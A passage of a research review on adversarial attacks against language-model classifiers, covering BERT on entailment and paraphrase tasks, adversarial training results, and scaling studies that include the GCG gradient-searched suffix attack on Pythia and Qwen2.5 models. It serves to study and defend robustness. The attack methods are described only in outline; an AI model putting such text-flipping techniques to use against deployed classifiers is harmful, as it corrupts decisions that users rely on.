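The improvement was much less complete on new kinds of sentence. When the team withheld some templates from the added data, BERT handled unfamiliar adverbs such as "probably" well, but its accuracy on one type of real entailment with a passive premise fell from 100% to 0%. The added data still contained many false entailments with passive premises, and BERT had probably learned to reject every example with a passive premise. On an outside dataset of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, accuracy on false entailments rose from 28% to 73% for short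 sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

In adversarial training, the model learns from altered texts with their original labels. Shi and Huang filled about 10% of each training batch with altered pairs and generated new ones as the model changed. BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 24.1% to 66.0% on QQP and from 23.8% to 87.0% on MRPC.

BERT was equally weak on both tasks before retraining, but its scores on them were 21 points apart afterward. Disputed labels may explain part of this gap, since people also agreed with the official labels less often on the altered QQP pairs.

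Retraining also reversed which pairs were easier to flip on both datasets. After-attack accuracy on different-meaning pairs rose from 14.8% to 79.0% on QQP and from 2.0% to 93.0% on MRPC, while accuracy on same-meaning pairs reached only 53.0% and 81.0%. The large gain on different-meaning pairs supports the idea that BERT had relied on shared words. But its accuracy on ordinary different-meaning pairs in MRPC fell from 66.4% to 55.2%.

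Adversarial training had a smaller effect on SST-2 in the single-word experiments by Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, but the attacks and models differ too much to say that sentiment is harder to defend than paraphrase. A fair comparison would retrain the same model on each task with the same attack and then check the altered labels.

### Larger models

Yang's team tested 13 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rates for eight of them.

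| Model | SST-2: clean accuracy | SST-2: success | MRPC: clean accuracy | MRPC: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 60 million | 91% | 73% | 80% | 96% |
| T5, 770 million | 87% | 94% | 89% | 78% |
| T5, 11 billion | 97% | 77% | 89% | 92% |
| OPT, 125 million | 88% | 16% | 83% | 22% |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 97% | 10% | 91% | 13% |
| OPT, 13 billion | 97% | 19% | 93% | 12% |
| Llama, 7 billion | 97% | 15% | 93% | 11% |
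| Llama, 13 billion | 96% | 16% | 92% | 12% |

Larger T5 models were not consistently harder to flip on either task. Larger OPT models were harder to flip on MRPC, and on SST-2 up to 6.7 billion parameters, but the SST-2 flip rate then nearly doubled in the largest model. The gap between the tasks narrowed and then reversed, so the largest OPT model was easier to flip on SST-2 than on MRPC.

Model family mattered much more than size. Yang and colleagues conclude that OPT and Llama, which generate text with a single decoder network, are more robust than T5, which has separate networks for processing input and generating output. But the attack may have searched less far on Llama, since on SST-2 it replaced only 9% of the words for Llama 7B, compared with about 20% for the largest T5 model. The results for the largest T5 model on IMDb film reviews also conflict. One table gives a success rate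 of 66%, while another gives 48% and assigns the 66% to Flan-T5, a version with extra training on instructions.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied a wider range of model sizes in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. The tasks were IMDb sentiment, spam detection, two judgments about chatbot answers, and two artificial tasks, including deciding whether one word is longer than another. Their main attack, GCG, uses gradients to find a separate ten-token suffix for each text.

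Whether larger models were harder to flip depended on the task. On IMDb, the suffixes flipped nearly 100% of correct answers for the smallest Pythia model and fewer than 20% for the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to flip than one with 124 million, and on word length, size made no clear difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were more robust on IMDb but not on spam. The team used different attack strengths for different tasks, so the results can't be used to rank the tasks by how easy they are to flip. The results do show that making a model larger can widen the gap in attack success between two tasks.

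Adversarial training protected models more reliably than size alone. In each round, the team attacked 200 more training texts and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary ones. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power. For a model of any given size, when a defender doubled the computing power used for training, an attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own.

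Training on suffixes also protected the models against a weaker suffix attack not used in training. When Howe and colleagues inserted the added tokens 90% of the way through the text instead, the larger Pythia models kept most of their protection on spam, while the smaller ones lost much of it. When the tokens went at the start of the text, no model of any size was reliably protected.
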